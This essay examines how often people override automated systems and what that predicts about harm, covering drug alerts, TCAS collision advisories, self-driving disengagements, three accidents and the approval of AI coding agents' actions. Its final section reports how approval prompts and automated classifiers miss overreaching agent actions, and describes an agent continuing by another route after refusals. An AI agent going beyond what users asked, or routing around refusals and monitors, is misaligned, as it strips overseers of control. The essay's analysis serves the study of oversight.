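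Only five of the 23 studies looked at adverse drug events, meaning harm caused by a medicine. The review's summary table marks the events due to inappropriate overrides as "increased" in all five, which supports a link between inappropriate overrides and harm. These results don't support a link between harm and the override rate, and the five studies could hardly have shown one, because their override rates all lay between 80% and 93%.

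### Collision warnings in the cockpit

Airliners carry TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, as a last defence if air traffic control fails to keep two aircraft apart. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) explains how it works. Once a second, TCAS sends a radio signal to nearby aircraft and estimates their distance and height from the replies. It then extrapolates both flight paths in a straight line. If it predicts a collision, it first warns the crew to look for the other aircraft. Some 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb", and displays the vertical speed to aim for.

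If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by data link so that one issues a climb advisory and the other a descend advisory. The pilots are supposed to disconnect the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre by hand. TCAS can't fly it for them, so a pilot overrides the system by ignoring the advisory or flying a different manoeuvre.

In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) of EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, measured how often pilots followed collision-avoidance advisories over the busiest part of Europe. They used 12 months of radar recordings covering more than nine million flight hours, with one first advisory for about every 7,000 hours. They analysed 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, leaving out one type whose required speed the recordings didn't include.

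They judged each pilot's response in two ways. One compared the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with the speed the advisory asked for. The other compared it with what a pilot could have achieved by then, allowing five seconds to react and a normal rate of acceleration:

| Pilot's response after eight seconds | Compared with the required speed | Compared with the achievable speed |
|---|---|---|
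| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| None | Not a separate category | 9% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

The change in the fourth row is large. Most of the apparent disobedience came from advisories to level off. Suppose TCAS issues one to a pilot climbing at 2,100 feet per minute. A pilot who responds exactly as the system's designers assumed will still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute after eight seconds, and the stricter comparison counts that as flying in the opposite direction. IATA, the airlines' trade association, recommends the more lenient measure and planned to add it to its data service for airlines in 2025.

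Even by that measure, pilots followed only 31% of advisories to climb or descend, compared with 63% of those to level off. Pilots in level flight were the least responsive. Of 38 who received an advisory to climb or descend, 24 did nothing noticeable and two followed it.

Pilots often have a reason for disregarding a collision avoidance advisory. Londner and Moss report in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories* that, in an analysis of American radar data, 51% of advisories came when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet vertically, the standard separation between traffic flying by instruments and traffic flying by sight. Another 12% came during approaches to parallel runways. American crews may disregard an advisory if they can clearly see the other aircraft and stay away from it.

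*Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) treats pilots' non-compliance with advisories from TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, as a conflict between the pilot's interests and the system's design. A manoeuvre has drawbacks, so a pilot who thinks a collision unlikely may reasonably carry on. But TCAS advisories are calculated on the assumption that the pilot will respond after five seconds. If false alarms are common, decisions that make sense to each pilot can make the whole system less safe.

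### What happens to the collision risk

Collisions between airliners are too rare for anyone to compare their frequency among pilots who follow advisories and pilots who don't. Kuchar and Drumm put the rate at about one per 100 million flight hours, more than ten times the hours in the European study. Michalski and Drozdowski therefore looked at how far apart the aircraft were vertically at their closest point. For advisories to climb or descend, combining their figures gives:

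| Pilot's response | Encounters | Average vertical separation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 7 | 460 feet |
| Too weak | 3 | 340 feet |
| None | 26 | 280 feet |
| Opposite direction | 2 | 100 feet |

The order is what we would expect if ignoring an advisory is dangerous. None of the seven pilots who followed their advisories came closer than 327 feet, while one who did nothing passed within 24 feet. But there were only 38 encounters, and some of the pilots who did nothing may have had the other aircraft in view and accepted a close pass. The table also leaves out encounters that ended 1,000 feet or more apart, which may include some of the advisories that worked best.

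This pattern does not hold for advisories to level off. Pilots who responded too weakly ended up with more separation on average than those who followed the advisory, about 810 feet against 680. Many of these aircraft were already about to level off 1,000 feet apart on air traffic control's instructions, and TCAS reacted to how fast they were approaching that height. In those cases, the pilot's response in the first eight seconds made little difference. According to FlightGlobal, EUROCONTROL acknowledged that its study was "not well placed" to determine directly whether poor compliance reduces safety.

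The estimates of collision risk come from models and simulations. In the early 2000s, EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Safety Letter* said the system reduces the risk by a factor of 25 if both aircraft have it and both pilots follow their advisories. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) gives a factor of about 8 if only one aircraft has it. Blajev and Drozdowski, in *TCAS RA not followed*, estimate that TCAS reduces the risk by a factor of about 5 overall, and by more when pilots comply better.

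If both pilots comply fully, 4% of the original risk remains, compared with about 20% overall. The whole difference can't be attributed to pilots, because some aircraft don't have TCAS and the estimates may rest on different assumptions about traffic. A pilot who ignores an advisory could also be more dangerous than one without the system, because the other aircraft's TCAS selects a direction on the assumption that both aircraft will move. One crew's decision not to follow its advisory contributed to the 2002 collision over Überlingen. Version 7.1 changed how TCAS reverses an advisory that isn't working, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested it on encounters in which one pilot ignores the advisory.

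Londner and Moss show that an average compliance rate can mislead even in a simulation. They used American radar records to estimate how the chance that a pilot responds to an advisory varies with the circumstances, such as whether the advisory requires the pilot to reverse direction. They then simulated dangerous encounters twice, once with these varying chances and once with the same average chance for every pilot. Using the average made the risk look lower than it was.

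Pilots can override the same share of advisories but ignore different numbers of urgent ones. Suppose 10 of 100 advisories are urgent, the other 90 are needless, and pilots follow 60 in total. If they follow both kinds equally often, they ignore four urgent ones. If they follow 65% of the needless ones but only 15% of the urgent ones, perhaps because those demand the most abrupt manoeuvres, they ignore eight or nine urgent ones.

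*Air Navigation Safety Performance* (2026), from the air traffic control trade body CANSO, makes much the same point about the minimum distances between aircraft. Some encounters that meet the minimum can still be dangerous, and some that breach it carry little risk.

Compliance figures also leave out aircraft that can't issue an advisory. In 14 days of European airline traffic, Michalski and Drozdowski found 696 flights (0.6%) with TCAS in a mode that only points out other traffic, and another 1,715 (1.4%) with no working TCAS. They think most crews in the first group selected that mode by mistake, though some reports may reflect technical faults. Any risk these flights added would not affect the compliance rate, because their crews had no advisories to follow or ignore.

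### Self-driving test cars

For about a decade, California published the best-known override statistics in AI. Companies testing self-driving cars on the state's roads had to report every disengagement, which roughly means each time the car stopped driving itself and a human driver took over. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles announced the reports for the year to November 2025 in *Autonomous vehicle permit holders in California logged more than 9 million test miles* (2026).

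California has since dropped the requirement. It adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations* (2026). The California DMV writes in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine interventions.

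Companies must now report system failures instead. A system failure is a malfunction that prevents the automated system from driving reliably and leads the test driver to take over. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* lists two other new measures, hard braking and immobilisations. Immobilisations apply to cars without a driver, which have nobody at the wheel to disengage the system.

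The department made the change after companies objected to reporting disengagements, but the old figures did have serious problems. The former rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as switching off the autonomous mode after a failure or when safe operation required it. The department's own later description is broader and includes routine interventions. A company that followed the rule's wording closely could leave out many takeovers that a more cautious company would report.

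*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns that such differences in reporting may make the data incomparable between companies, and even between years. The lowest rate for 2019 was 76 disengagements per million miles, or one every 13,000 miles. That rate might reflect excellent software, easy roads or patient drivers. Rates may also fall because drivers come to trust a car more and watch it less closely, even if its software stays the same.

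*Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) explains that studies typically treat disengagements as a sign of unsafe driving because it can be hard to tell who was responsible for a crash. That would work only if disengagements became more frequent as driving became more dangerous.

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) examined 145 crashes in San Francisco between December 2019 and November 2022, all involving test cars with a safety driver. In 82% of them, the car was still driving itself, so no override preceded the crash. In the other 18%, the system was disengaged just before the impact.

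*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) looked at the reasons for 41 disengagements involved in earlier crashes. Drivers made 19 of them as a precaution and 16 in reaction to someone else's reckless driving. None followed a fault in the car's sensors, hardware or software. The researchers had to create these categories because companies described causes in their own words. Some disengagements in the crash reports were also missing from the companies' disengagement reports.

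If crashes like these seldom follow a malfunction, as that last result suggests, the new rule's count of malfunctions may not predict them either. A car with working equipment could still turn at a dangerous moment, and companies might disagree about whether a takeover to prevent that turn was a response to a "system failure".

Crash reports also can't tell us about the crashes that drivers prevented. Suppose two companies each drive a million miles:

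| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes that would cause a crash | 100 | 20 |
| Mistakes the driver corrects | 95 | 10 |
| Precautionary takeovers | 400 | 0 |
| Disengagements | 495 | 10 |
| Crashes | 5 | 10 |

Company A has much worse software than the other company, with about 50 times as many disengagements but half as many crashes. If its drivers relaxed, its disengagements would fall and its crashes would rise. A third company with poor software and poor drivers could have many disengagements and many crashes. The disengagement rate rises with both poor software, which causes crashes, and alert drivers, who prevent them.

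### When the rate predicts harm

| Field | Override measure | Harm measure | Strength of link | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin pumps | Time out of automation | Time with glucose out of range | Trials show that automation helps; a link between users' rates and their results is plausible but unproven | Users' habits and age |
| Drug alerts | Share of alerts overridden | Adverse drug events | Some evidence for inappropriate overrides, none for the overall rate | Share of alerts that are false |
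| TCAS | Share of advisories not followed | Vertical separation and simulated collision risk | Clear in simulations; suggestive for climbs and descents, absent for levelling off | How dangerous the encounter was |
| Self-driving test cars | Disengagements per mile | Crashes | None established | Drivers' caution and companies' reporting |

These cases suggest that an override rate predicts harm only when the system is nearly always right and the override replaces its decision with something worse. A hospital or company can often check both conditions before anyone has counted the injuries.

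Insulin pumps come closest to meeting this condition. The program gets some doses wrong, but trials show that it does better than the manual control that replaces it, so users who spend more time out of automation should have worse blood sugar. A fair test would need users whose time in automation varied more than it did among Breton and Kovatchev's, or an experiment that varied how long the automation stayed on.

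The override rate for drug alerts is a poor measure of safety. Many of the warnings are false, so overriding them is often the right decision, and the rate doesn't distinguish those overrides from dangerous ones. The rate might be more informative for a short list of alerts about drug combinations that are almost never safe, where a high rate would be alarming.

TCAS fails if we count every advisory, because about half of the American ones came when the aircraft were safely apart. In close encounters that call for a climb or descent, the advisory is more likely to be right, and doing nothing is a poor substitute for following it. In the European data, these are also the encounters where separation shrinks when pilots don't comply.

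In a test car, an override hands control to a trained driver who is watching the road and may well drive better than software that is still under test. If the software improved until the car was much safer than its driver, most takeovers would add risk, and a high disengagement rate would be a bad sign for that new reason.

The condition was drawn from four cases, so it naturally fits them. The bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues provide a separate test. Risk scores like the ones these judges used are often wrong, so the condition implies that a judge's override rate should be a poor predictor of results. Consistent with this, the researchers found no significant relationship between the two. Yet most of the judges did worse than the algorithm, so the lack of a relationship does not show that their overrides were harmless.

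## Accidents in which an operator overrode a system or needed to

An override rate doesn't show what people knew when they stepped in. Accident investigators try to reconstruct this from recorders, logs and interviews, often second by second. They found that people had overridden an automated system that was right at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and in the mid-air collision near Überlingen. In two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, an automated function was wrong and the crews failed to stop it.

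### Three Mile Island

The reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania heated water under such high pressure that it didn't boil. At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied its steam generators stopped, and the water around the core grew hotter and expanded. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, and the reactor shut down automatically after eight seconds. The fuel still gave off heat, so the core needed a steady supply of cooling water.

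At Three Mile Island, a valve that should have closed within seconds stuck open, and water kept escaping. Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically, injecting about 1,000 gallons a minute. A few minutes later, an operator switched off one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded in *The Need for Change* (1979) that, even with the valve open, the core would have escaped damage if the operators had not reduced the flow.

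The operators thought the reactor had too much water. They judged the amount by the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system. But as the water around the core boiled, steam pushed water into this tank, so its level rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators had learned in training to keep the system from filling completely, because its pressure would then be hard to control. They also believed the relief valve had closed because of a light on the panel, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

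Some readings did point to a leak. The pressure was falling, and the temperature in the pipe behind the valve reached 285°F, above the 200°F that one emergency procedure gave as the sign of an open valve. The shift supervisor discounted the temperature because a small leak usually kept that pipe hot and the valve had just been open. More than 100 alarms went off in the first minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. No instrument showed directly that the water was turning to steam.

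The operators had plenty of time to reconsider. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes before somebody closed a backup valve. They then waited almost another hour before turning the emergency pumps back up, and kept them up for only 18 minutes. By then the core was severely damaged. The Commission estimated that too little radiation had escaped to cause a detectable number of cancers, but it put the financial cost at $1–2 billion.

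Other investigations had blamed operator error. The Commission agreed that the operators had turned a minor incident into a serious one, but it traced their mistake to poor training, confusing procedures, a badly designed control room and warnings that nobody passed on. Roger Mattson, a senior official at the nuclear regulator, testified that people had thought of the operator as "a force for good". Leaving operators out of a safety analysis therefore seemed cautious. In terms of the gain formula, the regulators had assumed that an override could only help.

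The accident also involved a disabled safeguard. Backup pumps for the steam generators started on time, but two valves on their lines were shut, so no water got through for eight minutes. Workers had closed those valves for a test two days earlier, and the Commission couldn't establish whether anyone had reopened them. A maintenance tag covered one of the two lights that would have alerted the operators. The delay didn't significantly affect the outcome, but it added to the confusion.

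### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people aboard and a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots were flying on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both. He was working at two desks while his colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years, and was trying to arrange another aircraft's landing over a faulty telephone line. Maintenance work had disabled the conflict alerts on his radar screen. A controller in Karlsruhe got an alert about two minutes before the collision but couldn't reach Zurich by phone.

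Both aircraft carried the collision-avoidance system TCAS. The German accident investigators reconstructed the last minute in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | Controller tells the crew to descend | |
| 36 | Crew starts to descend; TCAS advises "climb" | TCAS advises "descend", and the pilot complies |
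| 29 | Controller repeats his instruction | |
| 22 | | TCAS advises a faster descent |
| 13 | | Crew reports its descent, but the controller doesn't hear |
| 8 | TCAS advises a faster climb | |

All 71 people died. A copilot with no duties on the Tupolev's flight pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb, and the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot brought it up again just before the collision. The controller had meanwhile made matters worse by telling the crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was on their left.

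The controller didn't know about the TCAS advisories because the system didn't send them to the ground. The Tupolev's crew could have inferred that the Boeing had an instruction to descend, since TCAS coordinates its advisories, but nobody in the cockpit mentioned this. The BFU assumes that the crew would have obeyed TCAS if the controller hadn't spoken first.

Their manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory, but it also described air traffic control as the basic means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as an aid for crews who had lost contact with controllers. The airline's simulators had no TCAS for crews to practise with. According to James Albright's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (2012), American rules clearly gave TCAS priority, but the international rules didn't address conflicts between TCAS and a controller. The BFU listed the incomplete and contradictory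 rules among the causes, along with the controller's late instruction, the descent against the advisory, and the staffing in Zurich.

The controller's instruction might have worked by itself. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, about 1,100 feet below their original altitude. If the Boeing had stayed level and the Tupolev had flown exactly as it did, the Tupolev would have passed about that far beneath it. The override was fatal because the Boeing's crew obeyed the automation and descended too.

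BFU therefore recommended that pilots follow an advisory even if a controller instructs otherwise, unless doing so would be too dangerous, and that they never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. A pilot who thinks he has a better idea can't know whether the other crew will act on it too. BFU also asked for a system to send advisories to controllers automatically.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which was meant to prevent stalls. In a stall, the wings lose lift because the nose is too high relative to the oncoming air. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail, or stabilizer, to bring the nose down. It relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft had one on each side.

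Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a faulty left sensor, which at one point read 18° nose up while the right sensor read 3° nose down. According to the timeline in *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigators, MCAS pushed the nose down 21 times in a little over five minutes. Each time, the crew used the electric trim to bring it back up, and a few seconds later MCAS started again.

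The captain then handed control to the first officer, who countered MCAS with shorter commands. Over the last minute, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down for a total of about 24 seconds, and the first officer moved it nose-up for about 10. He also pulled on the control column with up to 93 pounds of force. The certification standard allows at most 75 pounds in tests, and only for short periods with two hands. The aircraft dived into the sea, and all 189 people aboard died.

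The captain and first officer had correctly overridden all 21 of those commands, an override rate and precision of 100%. This didn't save the aircraft, because MCAS could activate again after each correction. They needed to disable it. Two cockpit switches would have cut off the stabilizer's automatic movement, as AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* explains, but the crew didn't use them.

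The warnings the pilots received pointed to other problems. For most of the flight, the captain's control column shook to signal a stall, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. The first officer spent several minutes finding and reading a checklist for unreliable airspeed. The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) quotes the investigators' view that the lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training made it harder for crews to respond. An indicator that should have revealed the sensor error didn't work as intended.

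Boeing had assumed that a crew would deal with such a malfunction within three seconds. Boeing never tested repeated activation in a simulator, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). The investigators found that the assumptions about pilots' responses followed industry guidelines but were wrong.

The same aircraft had nearly the same problem the night before, on a flight from Denpasar to Jakarta. According to the investigators' findings, which AirInsight reproduces, that crew eventually recognised that the stabilizer was moving without their command. They disabled the faulty automated function with the two cutout switches, adjusted the stabilizer with a hand-operated wheel and completed the flight. Before take-off the captain had discussed the newly replaced sensor with an engineer. That may have helped him find the cause,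 though the engineer had also convinced him that the problem was solved.

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. Airways reports that Ethiopian investigators blamed only MCAS, which had again pushed the nose down repeatedly because of a faulty sensor. The US National Transportation Safety Board disagreed with parts of their report and attributed the sensor failure to a collision with an object, most likely a bird. It also called the finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to every operator four months before the crash. French investigators also published separate comments, a step that Flightradar24's *Ethiopian 302 final report* calls highly unusual.

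If the NTSB is right about the documents, lack of information explains less of the second crash than of the first. A pilot who knows that MCAS exists can still struggle to recognise it, or to regain control, when several warnings start at once close to the ground.

Boeing later changed MCAS so that it acts only if both sensors agree and only once in response to a false reading. Boeing also limited how far MCAS can move the stabilizer, so pilots can always overcome it with the control column. These changes make a false activation less likely, and if one occurs, the crew no longer has to find the right switches within seconds.

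### Telling the situations apart

A rule never to override the automation would have prevented the core damage at Three Mile Island and very probably the collision at Überlingen. On the 737 MAX, the same rule would have made the fatal crashes happen sooner and also killed the people on the flight from Denpasar, who survived. A general instruction to trust or distrust automation is therefore of little use to operators who can't tell which situation they are in.

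| Accident | What the operators believed | What they needed to know | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | The reactor had too much water | The valve was open and the water was boiling | Leave the pumps on |
| Überlingen | The controller had resolved the conflict | The other aircraft was descending on TCAS's advice | Obey TCAS |
| Lion Air 610 | Airspeed readings and flight controls were faulty | MCAS was acting on a false sensor reading | Disable the automatic stabilizer movement |

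At Three Mile Island and on the Lion Air flight, the system already had the data needed to detect the problem. A display that combined pressure and temperature could have shown the Three Mile Island operators that their reactor was boiling, and comparing the Lion Air plane's two sensors would have exposed the false reading. At Überlingen, the missing information was in another cockpit and had to be transmitted by someone.

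More time wouldn't necessarily have helped. The Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds to act on the advisory to climb, but the reactor operators had hours and still interpreted each new reading to fit their first belief. A fresh observer might have helped them more than extra time. The Commission heard conflicting evidence about who suggested closing the backup valve, but in one account it was a supervisor arriving for the next shift.

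### What accident reports leave out

Investigators usually start from harm, so they seldom learn of overrides that prevent it. They can also miss wrong overrides that happen to do no damage. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant whose reactor came from the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island's. The pressurizer level rose, the pressure fell, and operators wrongly interfered with the emergency pumps. There were no serious consequences, because the reactor was running at only 9% power, compared with 97% at Three Mile Island, and somebody closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes.

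The manufacturer and the regulator both investigated. One of the manufacturer's engineers warned in a memo that the same event at full power could well uncover the core and damage the fuel. Nobody sent plants new instructions, and 13 months after the memo the operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake. Aviation had a similar warning before Überlingen. James Albright describes how, in January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people aboard nearly collided in almost identical circumstances.

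Investigation reports can overstate how often overrides are wrong if investigators are more likely to examine the wrong ones. Suppose operators override a system 1,000 times, and 900 of those overrides are right. One in ten of the wrong overrides causes an accident. Investigators examine every accident but only one in 300 of the right overrides, so they write ten reports on wrong overrides and three on right ones. A reader of all 13 would think that 77% of overrides were wrong, when the true figure is 10%.

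The bias can also go in the opposite direction. The 737 MAX crashes are on record because crews failed to stop a faulty function, but accident files have no comparable record of the ordinary flights on which an automated system worked and the pilot had no reason to interfere. Michalski and Drozdowski could calculate how often pilots followed TCAS advisories because their radar recordings included uneventful encounters as well as dangerous ones. A collection of accidents doesn't include the total number of cases needed to calculate such a rate.

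Even the crew's recovery of the aircraft on the flight from Denpasar could easily have stayed obscure. According to the summary of KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), the crew's entry in the aircraft log was incomplete, and nobody fixed the sensor before the next flight. Indonesian rules require airlines to report serious incidents, including system failures that make an aircraft hard to control. But the detailed account of what the crew did comes from the investigation of the crash that followed. The recorder recovered from the sea also held data from the Denpasar flight.

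That flight shows that a crew could stop MCAS, but it doesn't show that most crews would. One crew out of three succeeded on the flights described here. Even if these flights were a random sample of such failures, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. But the sample isn't random, because investigators might never have heard about a crew that turned the switches early and reported only a faulty sensor.

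## Human approval and interruption of AI agents

An AI coding agent is a language model that carries out software tasks by reading and editing files, running commands and connecting to other services. Most of these actions are harmless or easy to undo, but one wrong command can delete a live database or publish a company's private code. The companies that make these agents therefore let people approve or reject actions before they happen, and can log every decision. Unlike accident files, these logs also include cases in which nothing went wrong.

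### Refusals, interruptions and standing permissions

Claude Code is the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic. In Manual mode, it stops and asks the user before it runs commands or changes files. An example prompt in Anthropic's documentation contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command and a question about whether to proceed. The user can approve, approve and choose not to see this question again, hand further decisions to an automated check, or refuse.

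The agent waits for the answer, so the person is in the loop. A refusal is an override that blocks one proposed action. A user can also interrupt the agent while it is working, to correct it or take over, and is then on the loop. A standing permission approves a type of action in advance, so the agent no longer asks about it. OpenAI's agent, Codex, offers much the same choices. Users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session (OpenAI, 2026). Codex does most of its work in a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and asks when it needs to go outside it.

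Refusing an agent's request blocks that action, but the agent still has its task and may try another route. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether its new route respected the limits those refusals were meant to set.

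An agent that finds another way to continue after a refusal is often doing what the user would want. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, of which 720 needed review and an automated reviewer denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the seven cases and asked the user in the other three. But someone who sees only the number of refusals can't tell whether the agent then took a safer route or attempted the same harm again. The Lion Air pilots had a similar problem, because blocking one MCAS command didn't stop the next.

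### What a 97% approval rate can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. The company suspects that many users approve prompts without reading them. It points out that users are evidently able to refuse, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval.

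A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness by itself, because most commands are safe and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of requests, a higher share than Claude Code's users do, yet it denied 90% of artificial test cases in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted.

The comparison with plans is less informative than it looks, because a plan can be safe and still be wrong. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about why they step in. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Many plan rejections probably reflected disagreements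 about how to do the work.

Plans also give people more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the ways agents ask for approval and finds that plans and previews of file changes provide the most information. Most prompts in products display a single raw command, which provides very little. A short, familiar-looking command may start a long script that the prompt doesn't display. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31, the prompt hadn't made the command's effect clear, and in 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. These reports can't show how often uninformative prompts lead to no damage.

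In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If that were true in practice, approving routine requests without reading them carefully would do little damage.

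### Dangerous commands among ordinary ones

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

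Anthropic then compared the testers with auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions instead of the user. This model, called a classifier, receives the user's messages and the proposed action. It does not receive the agent's own explanations, which might otherwise persuade it. The counts that Anthropic gives imply the following results for the planted commands:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
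|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, with a margin of error of about two percentage points, and auto mode caught 89%.

People caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If either a person or auto mode could have stopped a command, the two together would have caught 89.6%, barely more than auto mode alone.

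Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but so could differences between testers, because each saw only one planted command. Anthropic doesn't report how it chose when to swap in the command, and testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start. Even if fatigue caused the whole drop, it explains only a small part of the failure, because testers early in a session missed about 83%. Months of harmless prompts may have already given them the habit of approving without checking carefully, much as recruiters spent less time on each CV when their AI was more accurate.

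The testers also had less to lose than developers at work, because they used an environment built for the study, with none of their own projects in it. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Some testers may have seen the command, correctly decided that nothing important could break, and clicked yes. But people who know that someone is evaluating them might be more careful than usual, so it isn't clear which way the setting biased the result.

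Anthropic also doesn't say how often the testers refused harmless commands. Without this false override rate, we can't tell whether they failed to recognise danger or needed overwhelming evidence before refusing. Better explanations would help people who don't recognise danger, but people who have stopped reading wouldn't notice them.

### How much the automated check misses

The 89% applies to commands that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous, and real cases can be harder. In an earlier test, Anthropic collected 52 actions from its employees' sessions, all cases where the agent had gone too far, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true figure could be about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed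 code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the record of earlier versions.

Anthropic could have chosen a stricter check by using only the first of the classifier's two stages, a fast filter that tends to block actions. The second, slower stage rechecks whatever the filter blocked. In the same tests, the filter alone missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions but would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the second stage reduced the share of ordinary actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of overreaching actions missed to 17%.

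Whether the second stage is worth using depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how common dangerous actions are. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Over 100,000 actions, the second stage avoids about 8,100 needless blocks and lets through about ten more dangerous actions. It is therefore worth using if one missed dangerous action does less harm than roughly 800 needless blocks. A needless block does little harm here because the agent usually just tries something else, so a company with a lot to lose might prefer the stricter filter.

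Anthropic sells Claude Code, which is more attractive if it can run for hours without stopping. The experiment supported a change the company wanted to make, and in August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. This commercial interest is a reason for other researchers to repeat the test, although a 75-point gap is hard to attribute to small design choices.

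In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Simon Willison, an independent developer who writes about AI, accepts the main conclusion that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through.

Anthropic also acknowledged in the earlier post that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and in August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production systems (the ones customers use) themselves. The experiment doesn't show how much such a careful reviewer would catch. Someone who checks three important changes a day, on a system she knows, might catch far more than 17%.

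### People who caught more

People catch more in other settings. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions, more than four times the testers' rate. They also blocked about 6% of the actions the task required.

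The task was easier because the prompts described each action in plain words, the study took about 11 minutes, and overreach was so common that nobody sat through a long run of harmless requests. Some approvals weren't really mistakes. Most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but which did no harm. Excluding that call, participants blocked 68% of the overreaching actions.

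In a second group, an automated reviewer approved eight of the 18 actions itself and referred the other ten to the participant. Those ten included all seven cases of overreach, but participants still approved the overreach 46% of the time. Reducing the number of prompts from 18 to ten did not make participants noticeably stricter.

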